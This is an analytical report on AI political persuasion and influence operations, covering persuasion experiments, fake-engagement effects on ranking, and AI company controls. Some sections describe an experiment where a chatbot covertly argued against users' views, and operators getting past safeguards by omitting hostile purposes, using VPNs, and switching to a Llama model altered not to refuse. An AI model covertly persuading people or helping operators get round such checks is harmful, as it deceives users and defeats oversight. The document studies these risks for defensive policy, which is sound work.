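Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or listen sympathetically and draw out the listener's experiences. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and sympathetic listening did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the listener, which many people fear AI will exploit, added less than half a point on average.

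The researchers counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effect across all the conditions. This correlation may not be causal, since a model that makes more claims may differ in other ways too. Lin and colleagues told some of their models not to use facts, and the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Removing personalization made no significant difference.

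Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to newer models and found no overall gain. The prompt slightly helped Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the share of people persuaded fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

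The best test of length is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments, which began in October 2025, compared six models, ranging from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Ordinary crowd workers shifted their views by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. AI beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practiced against the AI, studied their old transcripts and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase small enough to be chance, and was still about four points below the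 AI's.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

| Format | Words the AI supplied | Average shift straight afterwards | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message to read | 200 | 6.1 to 6.9 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
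| Conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | No limit | About 9.0 to 10.5 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Conversation, AI held to human length and speed | About 350 in all | About 9.7 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Conversation, AI at its normal length and speed | About 1,900 in all | About 13.9 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

The experiments used different models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the gains from extra length shrink quickly. The unrestricted AI wrote more than five times as many words as the restricted one and made about three times as many checkable claims (37 against 12), but was only about 40 percent more persuasive. An operator who can hold someone's attention for a few hundred words can get most of the effect.

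Length seems to matter because longer text can hold more claims. In a statistical model that included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The restriction also lowered listeners' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned more than it lowered their sense that the partner understood them. But the restriction changed length, speed and claims at once, and none of these experiments varied length while holding the number of facts constant. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied length directly and found that longer arguments worked better, though its listeners were other AI models, which may not respond as people do.

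Claims didn't need to be true to persuade. In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be the least accurate, yet telling one model to invent its facts didn't make it more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, a method that suits an operator who doesn't care about accuracy.

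None of these experiments tested a single post of a sentence or two, which is what most of the operations in OpenAI's reports produced. Such a post has room for perhaps one or two claims, so at 0.3 points per claim it would move its readers by about half a point. This extrapolation is rough, and the first claims may persuade more than later ones, but it suggests that a comment moves each reader several times less than an essay does, even if the reader takes it in.

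The factors that change people's behavior may also differ from those that change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Learning new facts was associated with changes in opinion but not with signing.

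### The best text against the worst

The gap between models is narrow. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the most persuasive model moved people by 11.8 points and the least persuasive by 8.6, a ratio of about 1.4. In Chen, Kalla and Le's test, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 22.4 percentage points, and Grok 4 raised it by 18.8. Broader comparisons show larger differences. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average combination. In the contest with humans, the AI was nearly three times as persuasive as an untrained crowd worker.

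Reach varies far more than persuasiveness. The most-viewed tweet in the Fish Food batch got about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed one. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that this pattern is typical. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as ordinary content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If a control forced an operator to replace an excellent model with a mediocre one, the effect per reader might fall by a third, but the operator's reach can fall by that much on an ordinary bad day.

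Such a control would also have to keep the operator away from open-weight models. Hackenburg and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and moved people by about 6 points. They then trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn the small model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the effect to about 9 points, on a par with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have cut off access by closing the account. To avoid relying on OpenAI, an operator would also need an open-weight model to pick the replies, and a large set of conversations with people's views measured before and after.

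### Why laboratory effects shrink outside

People in experiments are paid to read to the end, and they answer questions minutes later. The researchers choose the subject, and nobody presents the opposing case. On social media, the same people could scroll past, and a rival campaign or a skeptical friend might have the last word. Nature Asia (2025) noted that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

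Experiments that hide who wrote a message are realistic in one respect, because influence operations also conceal who is behind them. Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not significantly reduce their persuasiveness, but a label that names an AI is different from one that names a foreign government. Goldstein and Chao's team did not tell participants that they had read propaganda until the survey was over, and an earlier warning might have changed the answers. Real readers also see clues that a survey leaves out, such as an account with 50 followers or a comment calling the post a fake.

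Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain in a real advertising campaign. The median answer was 14 percent, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, so the estimate is very uncertain.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, have since measured the gap directly. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,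 whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation about basic income in which the AI argued openly, as in a conventional experiment.

The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The eight-week stealth campaign moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate that the open conversation would have shifted 21 percentage points of the vote. They estimate about one point for the stealth campaign, with a margin of error that includes zero.

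Lack of exposure explains only part of the shortfall. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news to the app's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40 percent still never encountered the argument. Among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to bring up basic income were no more persuaded than the rest.

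People in the stealth group were somewhat more likely than those with the normal chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A bolder instruction would presumably have persuaded more people but also put off more of them.

A contractor who runs fake accounts can find an opening more easily than a company that slants its own chatbot, because the contractor can reply under posts where people are already arguing about the subject. But readers haven't spent four weeks learning to trust the contractor's persona, and nobody is paying them to stay. The 54 words inserted into a chat about something else are probably the best available stand-in for a fake comment that a reader sees while scrolling. The experiment exaggerated the effect in some ways, since participants had to hold ten conversations a week and few Americans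 have fixed views on the issue. It may have understated the effect in other ways, since the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and didn't train it to persuade.

The effects also shrink over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people who had taken part in the contest between AI and human persuaders five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. An operator who wants to influence a vote would have to reach people shortly before it or reach them repeatedly.

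### Can small effects add up?

The usual reply is that an AI can talk to millions of people at once, so a small effect on each could still add up to many votes. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

It is hard to get millions of people to talk to a political chatbot. In 2025 Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with their AI about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, the researchers calculated, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. This assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, but the transcripts suggested that they are harder to persuade. If the effect were only 14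 percent as large, as the experts guessed for ordinary advertising, the result would be about 8,000 votes.

In the same trial, each conversation cost about 5 cents in computing and several dollars in advertising and payments. A campaign of 1.1 million conversations would cost about $4 million, of which the AI's writing would account for less than $60,000. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a conventional video advertisement. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of the effect measured in the survey when used in the real world, and that the video would keep only 1 percent. If both kept 14 percent, the experts' median guess, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot between $340 and $530.

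Chatbots do better in that comparison with newer models. The Claude models that Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested first were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. In August 2025, the newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested moved opinion on college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. The newer models also wrote more, a median of 614 words per conversation against fewer than 300 in the earlier experiments, which fits the finding that volume drives persuasion. Even so, a chatbot one and a half times as persuasive as a video doesn't make up for a response rate below 1 percent.

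An influence operation can reach people without buying advertisements by having its personas message them directly, join their group chats or answer their posts. Its main expense is then the accounts, which platforms can remove. AI companies also have more chances to disrupt conversations than articles. An operator can generate an article once and show it to a million readers, even after losing access to the model, but conversations need the model at every turn, so a ban stops those in progress until the operator finds a replacement. Judging by the results for the small Llama model, an open-weight replacement might keep about half to two thirds of the effect per conversation, and the operator would still have to find people willing to talk.

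## What do fake likes, comments and shares do to ranking and to readers?

A fake like can help a post change minds even though it adds no argument. Ranking software may count the like as a sign that people want the post and show it to more of them. Readers may take the like as evidence of what other people think and give the post more weight.

### How a few fake shares can move a post up

Large platforms use software to rank the posts that could appear in a user's feed, partly by how many people have already liked, shared or commented on each one. Early engagement is an easy way to judge a post's quality, because if the first few hundred people respond to it, others probably will too. This method becomes unreliable when some of the early responses come from the author's own fake accounts.

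Platforms keep their exact formulas secret. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, wrote a simplified one for a simulated social network. The chance that a user reshares a post from the feed is proportional to

appeal × engagement × recency

Appeal runs from 0 to 1 and measures how attractive the post is on its own. Engagement is the number of times accounts the user follows have shared it. Recency starts at 1 and falls as the post ages, to 0.67 after one unit of time and 0.59 after two.

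Suppose a platform scores posts this way but counts likes and shares from any account. It shows each new post to 500 people. If the post scores at least 10 after an hour, the platform shows it to another 10,000 people. The contractor's post against the military base has an appeal of 0.2, and 20 of its first 500 readers react. It scores 0.2 × 20 × 0.67 = 2.7, so the platform stops showing it. With 60 fake shares added during that hour, it scores 0.2 × 80 × 0.67 = 10.7, and the platform shows it to the other 10,000. A local newspaper's post with twice the appeal would need 40 real reactions to score the same.

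The post's ranking now depends on how real readers react. If 1 percent of the new readers react, the post gains 100 real reactions. Even if the platform then deleted all 60 fake shares, the post would still score 0.2 × 120 × 0.59 = 14.2 after two hours. If only five of the new readers react, the score after deletion is about 3 and the post drops in the ranking. In both cases, the fake shares have already brought the post a larger audience, and deleting them doesn't undo that.

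The result also depends on whose engagement counts. In Truong and colleagues' formula, a share matters only to people who follow the account that made it, so 60 shares from accounts without followers would have no effect. An operator on such a platform would first have to gain real followers. Lists of trending topics are more vulnerable because they count activity across the whole platform. *Detecting FIMI*, a paper on tools for spotting foreign interference, cites research showing that social bots can hijack trending lists.

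In an experiment around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta randomly gave some consenting Facebook users a chronological feed and others a feed without reshared posts. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, later used the data to measure how much content from fake-account networks these people had seen. Both groups saw less of it than users with the normal feed. But they also used Facebook less, and too few participants had seen any such content for the researchers to tell whether it fell by more than other content did.

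### What visible popularity does to readers

The classic experiment on how popularity counts affect people's choices used music. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 visitors, mostly through a site for teenagers, to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

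A song could do well in one of the eight worlds and poorly in another, whereas the worlds would have ended up much alike if people had chosen by taste alone. The most popular songs also took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Differences between worlds and the concentration of downloads both grew when the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The ordered list is closer to a social media feed because it puts popular items first and shows how popular they are, but for the same reason it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of visible counts. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results with quite different participants.

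The download counts in those experiments were genuine. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 people used a similar site where the researchers had inverted the rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered, however, so false counts helped mediocre songs more than they hurt the best ones.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a news site where users vote comments up or down. A random selection of the comments received a single fake up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared. One fake up-vote made readers 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes this as path dependence, meaning that early ratings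 affect later ones. The inflation appeared under stories about politics and business but not under general news.

Fake down-votes drew some further down-votes, but MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that other users more than made up for them by voting the comments back up. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, warned that political operatives could exploit people's readiness to trust positive votes. The down-vote result suggests that they would find it harder to bury a critic's comment with negative ones.

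Downloading a free song or clicking an up-vote takes little effort, and neither shows that anyone changed a belief. Comments may do more to change beliefs because they contain arguments. The review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* covers an experiment on astroturfing, or faking widespread public support. Pro-Russian comments presented as ordinary opinion changed some readers' views and left them less certain. The comments both contained arguments and gave an impression of public support, so the result doesn't show which of the two changed readers' views.

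Language models help with fake comments but hardly at all with fake likes, which operators could automate long before chatbots existed.

### A simulated network under attack

Truong and colleagues used a computer model called SimSoM to test which tactic does the most damage when fake accounts enter a network, because testing this on real people would be unethical. They took 10,006 real Twitter accounts from 2017 data, which followed about 180 others on average, and added about 500 fake ones. At each step, an account either posts something new or reshares one of the 15 latest posts in its feed. Each post has a quality score and an appeal score, and posts by the fake accounts always have zero quality.

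The fake accounts can infiltrate the network by getting real accounts to follow them, deceive people with irresistibly appealing posts, or flood feeds by boosting engagement on their posts. The researchers compared the average quality of posts in real users' feeds with that in a network that had no fake accounts.

| Tactic | Setting | Remaining quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | Each real account has a 10 percent chance of following each fake one | Less than half |
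| Flooding | Engagement boosted 64 times, with a 1 percent chance of following | Less than 70 percent |
| Deception | Every fake post has maximum appeal, with a 1 percent chance of following | About 70 percent |
| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | Both at their highest settings | 40 percent |
| All three | All at their highest settings | 30 percent |

Infiltration does the most harm, but its highest setting is extreme. With 500 fake accounts and a 10 percent chance that a real user follows each one, a typical user follows about 50 fakes, more than a fifth of the accounts they follow. Each fake account has about 1,000 real followers in a community of 10,000. Operators might manage that in a few Facebook groups or among supporters of one cause, but not across a whole country. Most of the fake accounts in OpenAI's reports had far fewer followers.

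Under Truong and colleagues' assumptions, an irresistible post is about six times as attractive as the average real post. Making fake posts irresistible (deception) did nearly as much harm as multiplying their engagement by 64 (flooding), so in this model better content can partly replace fake engagement. But the persuasion experiments found nothing close to a sixfold gap between language models, although persuading people is not the same as getting them to share.

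Fake accounts lowered average quality across the network more when they gained followers at random than when they targeted users with many followers. Targeting concentrated the worthless posts in those users' feeds and had little effect on most of the network. That might still suit an operator who wanted to reach only the voters near a military base.

The model measures the quality of what people see but doesn't represent their beliefs. It assumes that real users all behave alike and never unfollow anyone, that each exposure to a post is equally likely to lead to a reshare, and that fake accounts are never removed. It leaves out search and the details of real recommendation software. The chance that a user follows a fake account is an input, so the model can't show how hard it is for these accounts to win followers.

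Fake accounts on real platforms differ in how well they place themselves. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) reconstructed chains of retweets from the 2019 British election. In the larger chains, coordinated accounts typically had about 10 percent of the influence that the best possible placement would have given them. The researchers identified these accounts by how similarly they behaved, so some may have belonged to ordinary activists.

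The result was different for accounts that Twitter had tied to state operations. Accounts in most Iranian operations, and in campaigns from Ecuador and Cuba, were at least as well placed to spread a message as the most central users in their networks. Accounts from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. These results describe the accounts' positions in their networks, based on a simulation in which every account has the same 30 percent chance of passing a message to each neighbor. The researchers did not measure how many people the messages reached.

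### Exposure in the 2016 and 2020 elections

Appel and colleagues measured exposure in 2020 using Meta's data on who had seen posts from 49 networks it had removed. Some of the networks had political aims, but most used politics to make money. Together they reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, 15 percent of its active users, and 3 million on Instagram. Meta counts a view when a post stays on screen for more than a quarter of a second. The average person reached on Facebook saw fewer than five of these posts in eight months.

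Three networks accounted for more than 70 percent of the people reached. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users, but 13 million saw its posts because people unconnected to the operation reshared them. Across all the networks, fewer than 6 percent of the people who saw this content on Facebook reshared it. Rally Forge also spent about $1.15 million on advertisements, possibly over a longer period. The case fits the simulation in one respect, since the operation's reach came from getting into real people's networks. It doesn't show how much fake engagement helped, and the reach figures leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily.

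Among study participants who saw any of these posts in the 41 days before the election, the posts made up an average of only 0.3 percent of the political content they saw on Facebook. For the most exposed 1 percent, the share was about 3 percent or more. These figures cover only networks that Meta caught and kept data on, and several of the researchers worked at Meta. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether exposure to two of the networks had changed people's knowledge, trust in the election or news habits, because exposed and unexposed people could have differed in too many other ways.

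The 2016 data are better suited to that question. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before the presidential campaign and again just before the vote, and matched their answers to the tweets in their feeds. In the last month before the vote, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian troll farm, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably already supported Donald Trump, received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. As in 2020, most people saw the posts because ordinary accounts they followed had shared them.

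People who saw more of these posts did not differ from people who saw fewer in how their views changed on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The best estimate for voting was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if users voted at the same rate as everyone else, even a 0.78-point shift toward Trump among them would have switched only about 0.16 percent of votes nationally.

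Eady and colleagues could exclude effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of their 18 measures of opinion. But that threshold is about six times the effect Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot, so the study could have missed an effect that small. The data also come from one platform and leave out images and videos, and the people compared were not randomly assigned to see the posts.

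A 2020 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with data from late 2017. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports that the study followed Twitter users over time and found no substantial effect of interacting with the Russian accounts on six political attitudes and behaviors. The people who interacted with the accounts tended to be polarized already, so the accounts had little room to change their views. Eady and colleagues point out that the study covered a single month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

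Both studies examine Russian accounts that people ran largely without today's language models. They are still the most direct evidence on whether a large operation changed voters' minds, and together they suggest that short posts persuaded readers very little, even though they reached millions. Eady and colleagues add that an operation can also have an effect through the reaction it provokes. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) similarly argues that exaggerated fear of foreign propaganda may itself reduce trust.

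### Seeming popular and silencing critics

Neither study asked people what they thought most other Americans believed, so neither could detect an operation that only made a view seem more popular than it was. CASA's *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* calls this illusion "synthetic consensus". It summarizes *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), which warns that networks of AI-run personas could enter online communities and make it seem that everyone there held a view. The music and up-vote experiments support only part of this forecast. They show that people respond to visible popularity, even when it is false, but not that a fake majority changes norms or votes.

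Faking a majority takes much less content than filling people's feeds. Suppose 30 residents comment under a local newspaper's story about the base, and ten of them oppose it. If the contractor adds 20 opposing comments, the opposing share of the thread rises from a third to three fifths. Those 20 comments would be a trivial share of what any reader sees in a day, so a study like Eady and colleagues' would find almost no exposure. But a council member who reads the thread to learn what residents think would wrongly conclude that most of them oppose the base. The contractor also doesn't need ranking software to promote the comments, because the newspaper's story already has readers.

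Driving away a critic takes even less reach, because only the critic has to see the hostile replies, and the platform's notifications will usually deliver them. Muchnik and colleagues found that other users undo unfair down-votes, but a sympathetic up-vote doesn't remove abusive messages from the critic's phone. The evidence on whether targets fall silent is thin. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays* cites a working paper that found changes in how often Twitter users posted, and in the mood of their posts, after the Internet Research Agency's bots had contacted them. But the working paper reports only a correlation, and the agency may have picked people whose habits were already changing.

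## What do refusals, account bans and access limits at AI companies achieve?

When an operator uses a hosted model to write fake comments, the AI company sees the request before anyone sees the comments. How much the company can achieve at that point depends on what the request reveals and what else the operator can use to write the comments.

### What each control can see

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, groups protections against malicious users into three kinds. The model can refuse harmful requests. If the model helps anyway, monitoring can catch the user before the damage grows. The company can allow access only to customers it trusts.

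Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. The model then accepts or declines each request based mostly on the conversation around it, without information about whether the user has a dozen other accounts or where the answer will go.

Classifiers are separate programs that score prompts and answers. They can block an answer or flag an account for human review. Running them across an account's whole history may also reveal that someone requests forty comments every morning. Investigators then read the flagged conversations, look for related accounts and search the internet for text the model generated. OpenAI (2025) described this as looking at patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges. If the evidence is strong enough, the company closes the accounts.

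OpenAI also blocks access from China and Russia, but operators can hide their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. OpenAI found that both Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs did this. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the same of the users who promoted the Burke Institute. The block mainly stops careless users, though a disguised location can still serve as a clue. In February 2026 OpenAI described a small group that drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. Its users connected through VPNs, mostly during working hours in mainland China, and wrote in simplified characters instead of the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong.

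Identity checks would make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. They would do less against firms for hire, which may be legally registered companies. For example, a private Chinese technology company probably ran Data Center Bandwagon. Identity checks would also burden dissidents, who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Rate limits cap how much text one customer can produce, but short comments require very little text. An operator with 100 fake accounts, each posting 20 comments of 30 words a day, would need 60,000 words a day. The AI that beat the champion debaters wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, so 60,000 words would cover only about 32 such conversations. A cap low enough to stop the comments would also stop a small firm's customer service chatbot. A cap could matter more for an operation that argues with people one at a time, because 10,000 conversations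 a day would take 19 million words.

### Ten comments for a marketer or a propagandist

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones because the harm depends on context outside the text. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that leads to a malicious page. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model has no access to the page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

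A marketer, a novelist and a propagandist could all ask an AI model for ten comments in different voices complaining about electricity bills. The deception happens later, when someone posts the comments under invented names, so a refusal strict enough to stop the propagandist would also stop the other two.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a 2024 study from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested 13 models with 2,200 requests for material that a British election disinformation campaign could use. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused the malicious requests also refused harmless ones about elections.

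Those models are now several generations old. The best evidence on newer ones is what operators obtained from ChatGPT in the cases OpenAI published in 2026.

| What the user asked for | Who asked | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to discredit a Japanese politician | User with ties to Chinese law enforcement | Refused |
| Editing of status reports on covert operations | The same user | Edited them |
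| Comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident | Data Center Bandwagon | Refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks |
| Comments and comic strips blaming data centers for high bills | Data Center Bandwagon | Produced them |
| Design for a system to monitor "key persons" online | Tech and Tariffs | Gave general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it |
| Emails offering officials paid consulting work | The supposed Hong Kong firm | Wrote them |

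In the cases OpenAI published, ChatGPT tended to refuse requests that named a victim or stated a hostile purpose, but usually helped with those that looked like ordinary office work. The cases don't show an overall refusal rate, because OpenAI reported only on accounts it caught and didn't count every request. They do suggest that an operator loses little by leaving the purpose out.

If few requests come from influence operations, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day for batches of short comments, and 100 of those requests come from influence operations. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 90 requests from operations and about 10,000 from everyone else. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would turn away about 111 innocent requests for each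 one from an operation.

Investigators have better odds of identifying an operation from an account's history. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an operation, and investigators find three unrelated clues, each 20 times as common among operators as among other customers. The clues might be a disguised location, a request to write as several different Americans, and a daily posting quota from a manager. Each clue multiplies the odds by 20, so the three together raise them from 1:10,000 to 8,000:10,000, a probability of about 44 percent. That justifies review by a person, but not an automatic ban. Real clues overlap, so the true probability would be lower.

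### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. OpenAI described a six-part plan. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings and blame her for the cost of living. They would also attack her position on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents in emailed complaints to politicians. Finally, they would stir up anger about American tariffs to draw attention away from China, and spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

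ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking. At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia and included a claim that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

It also listed hashtags, including a Japanese phrase that OpenAI translated as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found small numbers of posts on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. In November, accounts posted the same memes under a more idiomatic version of the hashtag. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so its owner presumably used another company's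 model or an open-weight one.

The operation drew almost no response. Its most popular YouTube video had four views, and its posts on X and Pixiv typically had no reactions. Its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user's report, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

The refusal delayed the campaign by at most two weeks, and the operators would have needed some of that time to set up accounts anyway. It may also have made their writing worse, since the first hashtag was awkward Japanese. The removals probably did more damage, but the evidence for them is the operator's own count. That count is believable because a unit reporting to its superiors has little reason to exaggerate its losses. The campaign might still have failed without the removals, because accounts a few days old rarely have followers. OpenAI also found only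 the posts that were still online, and the platforms may already have deleted more popular ones.

The campaign belonged to a much larger effort that the user called "cyber special operations". According to the user's reports, it had 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of accounts across more than 300 foreign platforms. The user also reported that teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and it had no evidence that either model wrote the attacks on Takaichi. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, received over 300 shares or comments.

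The effort may have had more success when it targeted critics directly. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguing with abusive replies, then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025, and a search for his name brought up impostors instead. This tactic turns the platform's enforcement against the person it should protect and needs hardly any writing, so a generation limit would barely affect it.

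### Moving to a model that nobody supervises

The clearest case of displacement is CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The network set up at least 300 sites between January and September 2025. Its operators had moved from Western AI services to their own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped pay for. They probably ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3, altered so that it no longer refused requests.

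Dougan complained at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that there was no very good model for amplifying Russian news, because of what he called Western bias. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain a model. His complaint suggests that the training of commercial models hindered him, though he may have meant the general slant of their output as much as their refusals.

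The move seems to have made the network's articles somewhat worse. Recorded Future found some that still contained the model's notes to its operators, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023 and a request for clearer instructions. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future took the notes as a sign of this. But DC Weekly published similar notes while using GPT-3, so part of the problem may be that operators don't read what they publish.

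A loss of quality matters little if the text is filler. Of 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or drawn any mention on social media. The others republished rewritten news. The network owed its reach to faked videos, forged documents and a group of pro-Russian influencers who shared them. The loss is moderate even for persuasive writing. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a Llama model about the same size as GPT-4o was roughly a third less persuasive.

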